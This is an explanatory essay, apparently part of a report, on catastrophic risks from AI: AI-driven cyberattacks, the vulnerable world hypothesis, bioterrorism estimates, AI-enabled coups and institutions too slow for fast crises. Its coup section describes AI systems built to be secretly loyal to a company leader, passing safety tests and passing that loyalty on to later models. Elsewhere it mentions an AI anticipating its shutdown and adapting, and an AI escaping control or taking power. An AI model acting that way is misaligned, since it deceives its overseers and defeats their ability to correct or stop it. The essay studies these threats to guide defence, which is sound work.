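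Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI also warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns that had been under way since at least October. They targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not say which American agencies were targeted or who was responsible, and it announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

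In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the FBI advised organisations to contain such attacks automatically but to have a person approve payments. Automatic containment is hard to adopt if Chismon is right about the risks of letting software act on live systems. An organisation would have to decide beforehand which machines it could tolerate having cut off by mistake.

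The words "marked" and "numerous" don't give a count, so it is unclear whether AI has caused many more successful break-ins or has mostly taken over work that criminals used to do by hand. The second possibility would explain how AI-assisted attacks could rise from September while experts in early November still saw no general surge in exploitation. The frameworks also leave obvious traces, so defenders may be catching a larger share of these attacks than of others. The NCSC warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

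Attackers also seem to take time to adopt new AI capabilities. An AI model first completed an attack on one of the AI Security Institute's ranges in April, about five months before the NCSC began to see the rise. Criminals may have been waiting for cheaper models or for software that made the models easy to use. But five months is much shorter than the years that many organisations take to replace an old computer system.

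### How far this falls short of catastrophe

The autumn warnings concern break-ins and stolen data, which could pass California's billion-dollar threshold but are far less severe than mass death or the collapse of essential systems. To cause either of those, an attack would have to disable services such as power or medical care for a long time, probably in many places at once.

Past cyberattacks rarely came close to that. Lohn notes that many scholars consider their effects small and reversible, partly because defenders can limit the worst-case damage. They keep backups, run equipment by hand when computers fail, use paper ballots and keep nuclear weapons off the open internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype in the past" about growing catastrophe. He was more worried about new groups getting powerful tools.

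Motives also affect how much damage attackers try to do. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want. Criminals mostly want money, and a victim who can't recover may not be able to pay. Governments that could do greater damage risk retaliation, including military retaliation. Terrorists may want destruction for its own sake, but Lohn observes that they have historically had little technical skill. AI could therefore change their abilities most, even if their aims stay the same.

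Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best test of what a capable government can do with cyberattacks in a war. CNAS concludes that they played a modest role, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so they were hard to have ready when the army needed them. AI could remove that obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra usually broke into its test network within a day. But a real campaign may still have slow parts, and Lohn points out that a single slow step, if it is necessary, makes the whole campaign slow.

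Something worse would probably come through shared software. Many organisations depend on the same programs and suppliers, so one flaw can expose thousands of them at once. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, and the company wanted to repair it as quickly as possible. An attacker could try to obstruct the repairs, and could strike several services that depend on one another.

The NCSC said in its November announcement, *Cyber chief*, that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed organisations that had bought "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. By December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, it was describing AI's progress as a change in the risk to every organisation.

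An attack on a power company might cause a short interruption or a long blackout, depending partly on whether engineers can run the equipment by hand. Lohn warns that AI could weaken this protection as it spreads, because companies may remove the manual controls and staff may forget how to use them. Slow adoption leaves many organisations with poor defences, but it also means that some of them still have staff who can work without the computers.

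## More people able to cause mass harm, and fewer needed to seize power

The criminals of autumn 2026 used AI to do faster what skilled attackers could already do. AI might also let ordinary people kill on a scale that only governments can manage today. And a would-be ruler who once needed thousands of soldiers and officials might need only a few people and many machines. A policy that reduces one of these dangers can make the other worse, because restricting powerful AI to a few people could make mass killing less likely but a coup more likely.

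### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey, such as nuclear weapons. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

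Bostrom's precise hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, especially when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, now more than 1.2 billion, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

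Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which physicists in the 1930s found a way to build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Keeping the simpler method secret would only have delayed the problem, because others would have worked it out. Governments could have tried to confiscate every battery and pane of glass, but Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed anyway. A few hundred people who each destroyed a city would have been enough to destroy civilisation.

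Whether a technology is a black ball depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He also describes vulnerabilities that involve no fanatics, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever country strikes first.

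Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. This is a good objection to the claim that the trend already exists, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, because a sudden discovery like the easy bomb would not be preceded by a trend in the data. Still, the lack of data means the case for the hypothesis rests mostly on thought experiments.

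### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for much the same idea, meaning recipes that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even without stronger policing, it is extremely unlikely that any set of abilities would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He writes that he implicitly believed this for most of his life.

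In *Which Future?* (2026), he asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, having since come to think that a yes-or-no question is the wrong one. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly puts "world-changing destruction" within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

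Nielsen sets out how AI would make this worse in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He observes that a deep understanding of nature helps people do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. People will want AI that understands nature as deeply as possible, because the benefits are so large. Some will build it without safeguards, since armies, open-source developers and companies disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Others will strip the safeguards from models they have downloaded. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that making AI obey its users won't remove the danger, which comes from what the AI lets them do.

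The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen thinks such AI might quickly find recipes that people would otherwise have found only after centuries, or never. But he does not show that any such recipes exist. He mentions mirror bacteria as one candidate. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists working towards them have published a joint warning and abandoned the work.

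Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people have always dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and he concedes that this has worked for thousands of inventions. Fire shows that a society can live with a destructive ability that everyone has. Anyone can buy matches, and as of 2014 Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including fire-resistant materials, alarms and inspections, rather than trying to make matches harmless. But Nielsen worries that such defences develop only as fast as institutions can act, while AI could discover new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have.

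Whether something is a recipe for ruin can also depend on the defences against it. Nielsen points out in his notes on Bostrom that a pathogen's ability to start a pandemic depends partly on the immunity of the people exposed to it. A vaccine or cleaner indoor air could therefore make a dangerous discovery much less dangerous, if it came in time.

### The many-actors formula

Bostrom's argument about the easy bomb relies on large numbers. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

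P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| People able to cause a catastrophe (N) | Yearly chance if p is one in a million | Yearly chance if p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 million | over 99.9 per cent | 10 per cent |

If each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of doing so in a given year, a thousand such people would cause one about once in a thousand years, while ten million would almost certainly cause one every year. The risk rises with the number of able people even if nobody becomes more malicious. But the result is very sensitive to p. If p is a hundred times lower, a million able people produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, which is serious but far from near-certainty.

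The formula also treats p as the same for everyone. Differences between people hardly matter if the average stays the same as N grows, but the average may well change because the people who gain an ability last are usually the least skilled. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps. It finds that when there are many steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor such as a government, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

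Reducing the number of steps in a task helps amateurs more than experts. Suppose a government laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, an amateur has a 30 per cent chance, and a thousand amateurs try for every laboratory. If the work takes ten steps, laboratories succeed about 60 times as often as amateurs do in total. If it takes three, the amateurs together succeed 37 times as often as the laboratories. AI could have a similar effect without removing any steps. If it doubled the amateurs' chance at each of the ten steps, they would succeed about a thousand times as often as before.

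People also do not act independently. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give other people the idea. Suppose a million people could attack, and an average of one does so each year. If the attacks are independent, 63 per cent of years will have at least one. If they come in waves of ten, once a decade, only 10 per cent of years will have any, but hospitals and police will then face ten at once. Governments might also respond to the first attack by imposing controls that prevent the next one.

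### How many people would want to

The chance p that an able person causes a catastrophe in a given year is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. One in a million is a very high value for p. If one attempt in ten succeeded, it would require ten of every million able people to attempt mass murder each year, which is at least an eighth of the American homicide rate.

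Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the rate of attempts far lower. He considers lone attackers and very small groups who might engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates that, for every million people able to do this, between 0.01 and 0.3 each year would spend at least a month trying. He bases this on other kinds of violence, a survey of experts and forecasters, and a few historical cases in which someone might plausibly have chosen a contagious weapon if one had been available. The historical evidence is thin, with only about two such cases among science graduates in thirty years.

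Experts disagree about whether bioterrorism has been rare because few people wanted to attempt it or because few were able to. Most terrorists want attention or political concessions, and a contagious disease would kill their own supporters too. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. But doomsday cults don't have these reasons for restraint, and somebody acting alone may have no supporters to protect. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because it was technically difficult. If so, attempts could become more common as the work gets easier, and the historical rate would underestimate the future rate.

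Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, shows that a group can have both the wish to cause mass harm and a fair amount of skill. Nielsen recounts that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. It began by predicting an apocalypse from which its members would be saved. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause an apocalypse. The cult tried biological weapons without success before it turned to nerve gas.

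Most attempts by terrorists and other armed groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fail. Righetti cites a database of 581 such attempts, of which 263 succeeded. Only 10 of the 48 individuals who wanted a biological agent obtained one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that a biological or chemical attack becomes about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. On that pattern, an attack that kills at least a million people is about a thousand times rarer than one that kills at least one. But the pattern reflects what past attackers were able to do, and AI might change that.

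### What keeps the number of able people small

Predictions that biology would soon be easy enough for terrorists are more than twenty years old. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) traces the worry about amateurs partly to a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". The paper calls it a myth that amateur biology could equip terrorists. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic since then, although the tools have become cheaper and better.

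*Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) argues that a technology depends on much more than materials and instructions, including tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down), lessons an institution has retained from earlier failures, and luck. It cites interviews with a team that had made poliovirus from its genetic sequence, which suggested that even virologists who knew the system well would find the experiment slow and very hard to repeat.

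An attacker faces other obstacles before and after the laboratory work. Choosing an agent that would spread is difficult, and experts disagree about whether candidates in the scientific literature would cause an epidemic. Many companies that make DNA to order check what customers request, but some don't. Equipment costs more than most people could pay, and the attacker has to keep it working in sterile conditions without attracting attention. Aum Shinrikyo may have failed to produce a biological weapon because it couldn't keep its equipment sterile. Attackers have also failed at spreading an agent. The experts Righetti interviewed generally considered the laboratory work harder than these practical problems. They also told him that no single obstacle stops every attempt, so removing several at once could increase the risk much more than removing one.

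AI weakens these obstacles unequally. It helps most by supplying knowledge, such as explaining a protocol or working out why an experiment failed, which is part of what a supervisor does for a student. It may also help an attacker plan. It cannot yet supply manual lab skill, and it doesn't make DNA companies less careful. If AI designed new pathogens, it would remove a different obstacle, the scarcity of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. That would raise both the number of deaths in a successful attack and the number of people who could carry one out.

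Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could now engineer a virus and get past the practical obstacles. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan, that number would rise to 981,000. In his model, the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people would then rise from 0.15 per cent a year to about 1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a decade.

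These figures imply that p is between one and two in 100 million, close to the right-hand column of the table. The average also falls as more people gain the ability. The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti considers most of the newcomers less likely to try. The average would fall further if he did not also assume that AI doubles the rate of attempts among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

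Righetti's estimate for the scenario with AI is very uncertain, ranging from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent a year. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave a median estimate of 0.6 per cent. The scenario assumes that governments and companies add no new protections, and that AI helps far more than it did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

In Righetti's central estimate, an epidemic of this kind might kill about 2.5 million people. Almost anyone would call that a catastrophe, but it is about 1/500 of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. A vulnerable world would require a much worse pathogen than those in this model, or many attacks at once.

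Some specialists think this line of work focuses on the wrong attacker. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies pay too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist groups. Sandberg and Nelson's model supports them as long as making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps. AI would also help a state laboratory, which would already have trained staff, money and equipment.

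### Rulers who no longer need people to obey

Unlike a lone attacker, a person who wants to seize a country depends on many other people. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

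In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this protection. If AI that obeyed a dictator ran government offices and controlled armed drones and robots, he would no longer depend on human supporters who could abandon him. The regime might also last longer, because human supporters lose faith, grow old and quarrel over the succession, while a ruler could store and copy AI systems without changing whom they obey.

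*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could take power, even in an established democracy. In the most open one, a head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader even when the law forbids it. Each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency measure, so there may be no obvious moment to object.

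The leader of an AI company could also build systems that are secretly loyal to that leader. Such a system would pass its safety tests and behave normally for years, then act on the leader's behalf when the opportunity came. If companies used it to train later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought robots controlled by such a system would not know that the robots were loyal to someone else.

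A few officials or executives could also seize power by keeping the most capable AI to themselves and using it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, even if the AI had no hidden loyalty to them. They would have something like a huge expert staff that never leaks, while their opponents relied on people and older models. A lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when AI is improving faster.

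A coup that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by someone refusing to take part. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.6 per cent. If the plotters need only ten people, it is 60 per cent, and if they need three, it is 86 per cent. In reality the decisions are not independent, because soldiers and officials watch one another and many will join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters can also replace someone who refuses. Needing many people is therefore a weaker safeguard than the calculation suggests, but it still gives a plan more chances to leak or stall.

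Slow adoption of AI makes it harder for a small group to seize power, because armies, courts and tax offices are still staffed by people and the robots a company would need for a coup have not been built. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company at the frontier could build an automated army from scratch, but that assumes factories can expand with hardly any human labour. Surveillance needs much less new hardware, since cameras and phones are already widespread and AI can analyse what they record. A government could therefore use AI to identify its opponents long before it could replace its soldiers with machines.

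### Whether a few people could keep such a plan secret

Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that a company could use AI to seize power, because he can't imagine a plausible way for it to happen. The chief executive would need help from the staff who train the AI's values and from the security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes. Alexander compares this to a hospital executive persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because most people would refuse, and any of them could tell the police.

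The comparison is persuasive for today's companies. It becomes weaker as AI takes over those employees' work, which has already happened with most of the coding at Anthropic. If AI also trains the next model and reviews the security logs, a chief executive who controls that AI has fewer people to persuade. How hard the plan would be to hide then depends on how many people outside the company's management can inspect what the AI is doing.

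Alexander finds a coup from inside government "scarier", though he thinks Americans would have many chances to learn of a plot and stop it. A government already commands an army and can classify information, so its leaders would need to hide less. Such a coup might also look legal most of the way through.

Alexander adds that a successful coup might turn out well for most people. He argues that in a world of abundance, a completely secure dictator would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. But rulers also punish people out of fear, pride or conviction, and one who sincerely believed in a cruel doctrine could impose it for as long as the machines kept working. Even people who lived comfortably under a permanent dictatorship would have lost the ability to govern themselves. Even if AI doesn't wipe people out, Alexander gives a 30 per cent chance that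 something else will permanently curtail humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war.

Plotters who used AI to seize power would be taking a risk too. A contributor to the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would make it much easier for the AI to take power instead.

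### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

If AI could help millions of people make a weapon, the obvious remedy is to let fewer people use it. Alexander expects companies to train their closed models not to assist with bioweapons, and governments to ban open models after the first serious scare. Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse want frontier AI to stay available to many parties, within and across countries, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise want developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent institutions. A ban on open models would make an epidemic less likely, but it would leave the strongest AI with a handful of companies and the governments that can give them orders.

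Surveillance involves the same conflict. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", perhaps in place before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and even coup plotters, but warn that it would also help authoritarian governments find dissenters. A surveillance system would not protect people from a coup by those who run it, because they decide whom it watches.

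The two dangers can also make each other worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that harms from AI, including wider access to weapons and greater concentration of power, could together be much worse than the sum of their parts. An epidemic that killed a million people would create enormous public demand for monitoring and emergency powers. A government that already wanted those powers could easily keep them afterwards, and harsh policing might give more people a motive for revenge.

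The two dangers involve very different numbers of people, which limits the conflict between preventing one and preventing the other. Keeping power balanced might take a hundred independent institutions with access to the best AI, such as courts, legislatures, universities and rival companies. If p is one in a million, a hundred people able to cause a catastrophe produce a yearly risk of only 0.01 per cent. The risk becomes substantial when the number reaches hundreds of thousands or millions. But if each institution gave 10,000 employees unrestricted access, the total would be a million, so the institutions would have to limit who could use the most dangerous functions.

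Controls on physical materials avoid much of the problem. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) finds the greatest risk where powerful design tools and broad access to synthetic DNA are combined with weak rules and unclear responsibility. Its suggestions include mandatory screening, records of orders and clear liability. Requiring DNA companies to check their customers doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI for law, politics or journalism, and would do little to help a general stage a coup. Bostrom's narrower proposal, to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else, would concentrate control of that industry but not of a country.

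Companies could make a similar distinction between abilities. Few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a developer can reserve that help for vetted researchers and still give everyone else its best model for other work. Help with hacking is harder to restrict this way, because criminals, hospital security teams and coup plotters could all use the same skill. Keeping it from millions of people would deny it to small organisations that need it to find their own security weaknesses, and leave it with the governments and companies best placed to use it to take power.

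## How institutions fail when events outrun them

Whether an epidemic, a cyberattack or an attempted coup becomes a catastrophe depends partly on how quickly governments, courts and regulators respond. An institution has to notice a threat, decide what to do and then act. It fails if the harm is done before it acts, or if cases arrive faster than it can handle them. A fire brigade, for example, can fail because the engine arrives after the house has burned down, or because ten houses are on fire and it has only one engine.

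### How a backlog grows

Suppose a regulator can settle ten cases a year, so each takes about five weeks of work on average. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to its settlement:

T = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are in cases per year, and T is in years. If five cases arrive each year, T is a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks.

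| Cases arriving per year | Average time to settle a case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 6 months | 4 |
| 9 | 1 year | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 years | 19 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A regulator that can handle ten cases a year and receives nine is idle for a tenth of its time, yet the average case can take a year to resolve, most of it spent waiting. Cases that arrive close together have to wait for each other, and the regulator can't use its idle weeks to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. An institution can therefore seem to be coping until shortly before it fails. If new technology made cases arrive ten times as often, any institution that now spends a tenth or more of its time on them would fall permanently behind.

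Small improvements also help most when an institution is near the limit of its capacity. If the regulator that receives nine cases a year could settle eleven instead of ten, the average delay would fall from a year to six months. Setting priorities helps even more. If one case in ten is urgent and the regulator drops everything else to deal with it, urgent cases take about six weeks, and the others take 13 months instead of 12. A long backlog is therefore most dangerous when nobody can tell which cases are urgent, or when most of them are urgent.

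### Thirteen days in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, the pace of progress they expect from AI. In this version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

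In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, the harm comes from unequal acceleration. Technology advances ten times as fast, but people still need as long as before to think, argue and learn, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same. They quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different course, "filled with far more risks".

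The thought experiment makes crises both more frequent and shorter, but one can happen without the other. Faster research would probably produce new weapons, and so new crises, more often, without necessarily making each crisis shorter. The missile crisis took days partly because ships had to cross an ocean and crews had to prepare launch sites, and faster research would not have sped up either. More frequent crises add to an institution's backlog, while shorter ones leave it less time to respond to each. That time depends on the technology, and crises have become shortest where software carries out most of the steps, as in finance.

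### A bank run that took two days

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold some of its investments and needed to raise money. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday.

The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, later reviewed its own part in the failure. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, its examiners had identified weaknesses in how the bank handled the risk of rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. The bank failed before they finalized a planned downgrade of its rating for that risk. In its review, the Federal Reserve called the supervision "too deliberative" because staff kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. Meanwhile, the bank's assets had grown from $71 billion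 in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021.

The rescue was much faster. On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Fed, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, promised in a joint statement (2023) that all the bank's depositors would have access to their money on Monday. The agencies also protected depositors at Signature Bank and announced a new Federal Reserve lending programme that evening (the law firm Sidley, *Federal Banking Regulators Announce Full Deposit Insurance Coverage of Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023).

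The Federal Reserve spent more than two years on a weakness it had already noticed, then helped arrange a rescue in two days. Officials already had the legal power they used, because the law allowed an exception when a bank's failure threatened the whole financial system. They were also lucky that banks were shut for the weekend, since a run on a market that never closes would not have given them those two days.

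### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was set to make up 9 per cent of all trading in these contracts "without regard to price or time". Prices were already falling, and soon hardly any buyers were left.

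Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the result to the Senate two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010). The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. One share that had opened above $40 traded at one point for a penny.

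No official could have noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted in that time. The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading after a large fall, but even a drop of more than 9 per cent was too small to trigger it. A separate safeguard at the Chicago exchange where the futures traded did help, by stopping trading for five seconds. Futures prices stabilised when trading resumed. But many individual shares continued to fall, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

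The exchanges agreed on a common standard that day and cancelled the most distorted trades, in 326 different securities. Within two weeks, they had proposed a reasonable protection, a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 index that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. They did so before anyone fully understood what had gone wrong. Schapiro's staff were still working through a record of more than 17 million trades from a single hour, and she could offer only working hypotheses.

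### Covid's lost month

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. *COVID-19* (2021), an independent panel's summary report on the international response, calls the formal alert procedures "much too slow" and criticises the many countries that then waited to see what would happen. The panel described February 2020 as "a lost month", according to *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (Cyprus Mail, 2021).

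The British government introduced voluntary Covid restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Britain's public inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, as RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) reports. That estimate comes from a model, which can't show for certain how people would have responded to an earlier order.

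The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry also found Britain might have avoided a lockdown if voluntary measures had begun before 16 March. The government had more than six weeks between the international alarm and that date. As with Silicon Valley Bank, the slow step was deciding, even though banks had failed and epidemics had spread many times before.

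These cases support the premise that institutions respond slowly, but they are weaker evidence that institutions can't respond faster, because the bank's supervisors and the British government had time to act and didn't use it. The cases also provide little evidence about backlogs, because each institution was dealing with one main emergency. The surge of software fixes in 2026 is a closer example of a backlog, because AI found flaws faster than many organisations could install the updates.

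### When AI makes the trades

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. In their model, a bank can gain by keeping its investments through a fall in prices if other banks do the same, but if the others are about to sell, it wants to sell first. AI systems that process news quickly and learn from much the same data are likely to reach the same conclusion at almost the same moment, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

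The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, where Danielsson works, expects AI to smooth small price movements on ordinary days but to make extreme ones more likely. Supervisors might then mistake a calm market for a safe one. AI is also least reliable in a crisis, because it has few past crises to learn from and each is different.

Authorities might not be able to stop such a crisis by switching off the AI. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that a circuit breaker only suspends trading, while a bank may depend on AI for many other operations. Shutting the AI down could do more damage than leaving it on, and the AI might anticipate the shutdown and adapt.

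No crisis has yet tested this model. The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows that depositors can empty a bank in two days without AI making the decision for them. In a separate brief for policymakers, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write that AI does not appear to pose a fundamental threat to financial stability but makes existing weaknesses worse. If so, authorities could do much to protect banks before a crisis, for example by requiring them to borrow less and keep more cash. A bank that can survive a large withdrawal on its own doesn't need an official to act within minutes. According to the Federal Reserve's review, higher requirements would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient, though they might not have saved it.

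### A catastrophe with no decisive failure

The central idea of Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) is that a government might cope with any one fast crisis but fail if several came at once. Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used to expect an AI catastrophe to have a more specific cause. He now thinks the typical one would be messy, with no single identifiable mistake behind it.

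In his scenario, AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. Progress from AI that transforms the economy to AI far beyond human ability then takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so none dares to slow down. Their systems follow instructions well enough to be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to make the next generation reliably safe. Accidents happen regularly, and some kill people, but each seems too small to justify giving up the benefits. Politicians know that AI is important but have no detailed plan. Companies and the military share control of it without clearly dividing responsibility.

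Several dangers then become serious at about the same time. Rival countries might go to war over AI, or a malicious group might release an engineered disease. A company or a country might become too powerful for anyone to restrain, or an AI might escape human control. Everyone behaves understandably given their incentives and the little time they have, but blames somebody else. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. Eventually, one danger leads to irreversible harm.

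Dangers that arrive together can be harder to handle than the same dangers arriving separately, even if none causes another, because the same few officials must divide their attention among them. Suppose institutions would handle each of five dangers safely 90 per cent of the time if they could concentrate on it. They would get through all five about 59 per cent of the time. If facing all five together reduced their chance with each one to 80 per cent, they would get through all five only about 33 per cent of the time.

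Hobbhahn's scenario is his median picture of how a catastrophe would happen, not of the future in general, and he thinks AI development could also go very well. He finds it unsatisfying that he can't predict which danger would strike first or exactly how things would go wrong. This also weakens the argument, because a scenario that allows for almost any failure is hard to test. His comparison to the Cold War is mixed evidence, since that period had plenty of tension and hurried decisions but ended without a nuclear war.

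AI systems in late 2026 still struggle to choose which research problems matter, so they would have to improve a lot to replace a top researcher in 2027, as they do in the scenario. Hobbhahn also assumed that governments would take no drastic action, but the American government had already held back some models in 2026. If the transition takes ten years instead of three, the same dangers are more likely to come one at a time.

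### Improvisation and emergency powers

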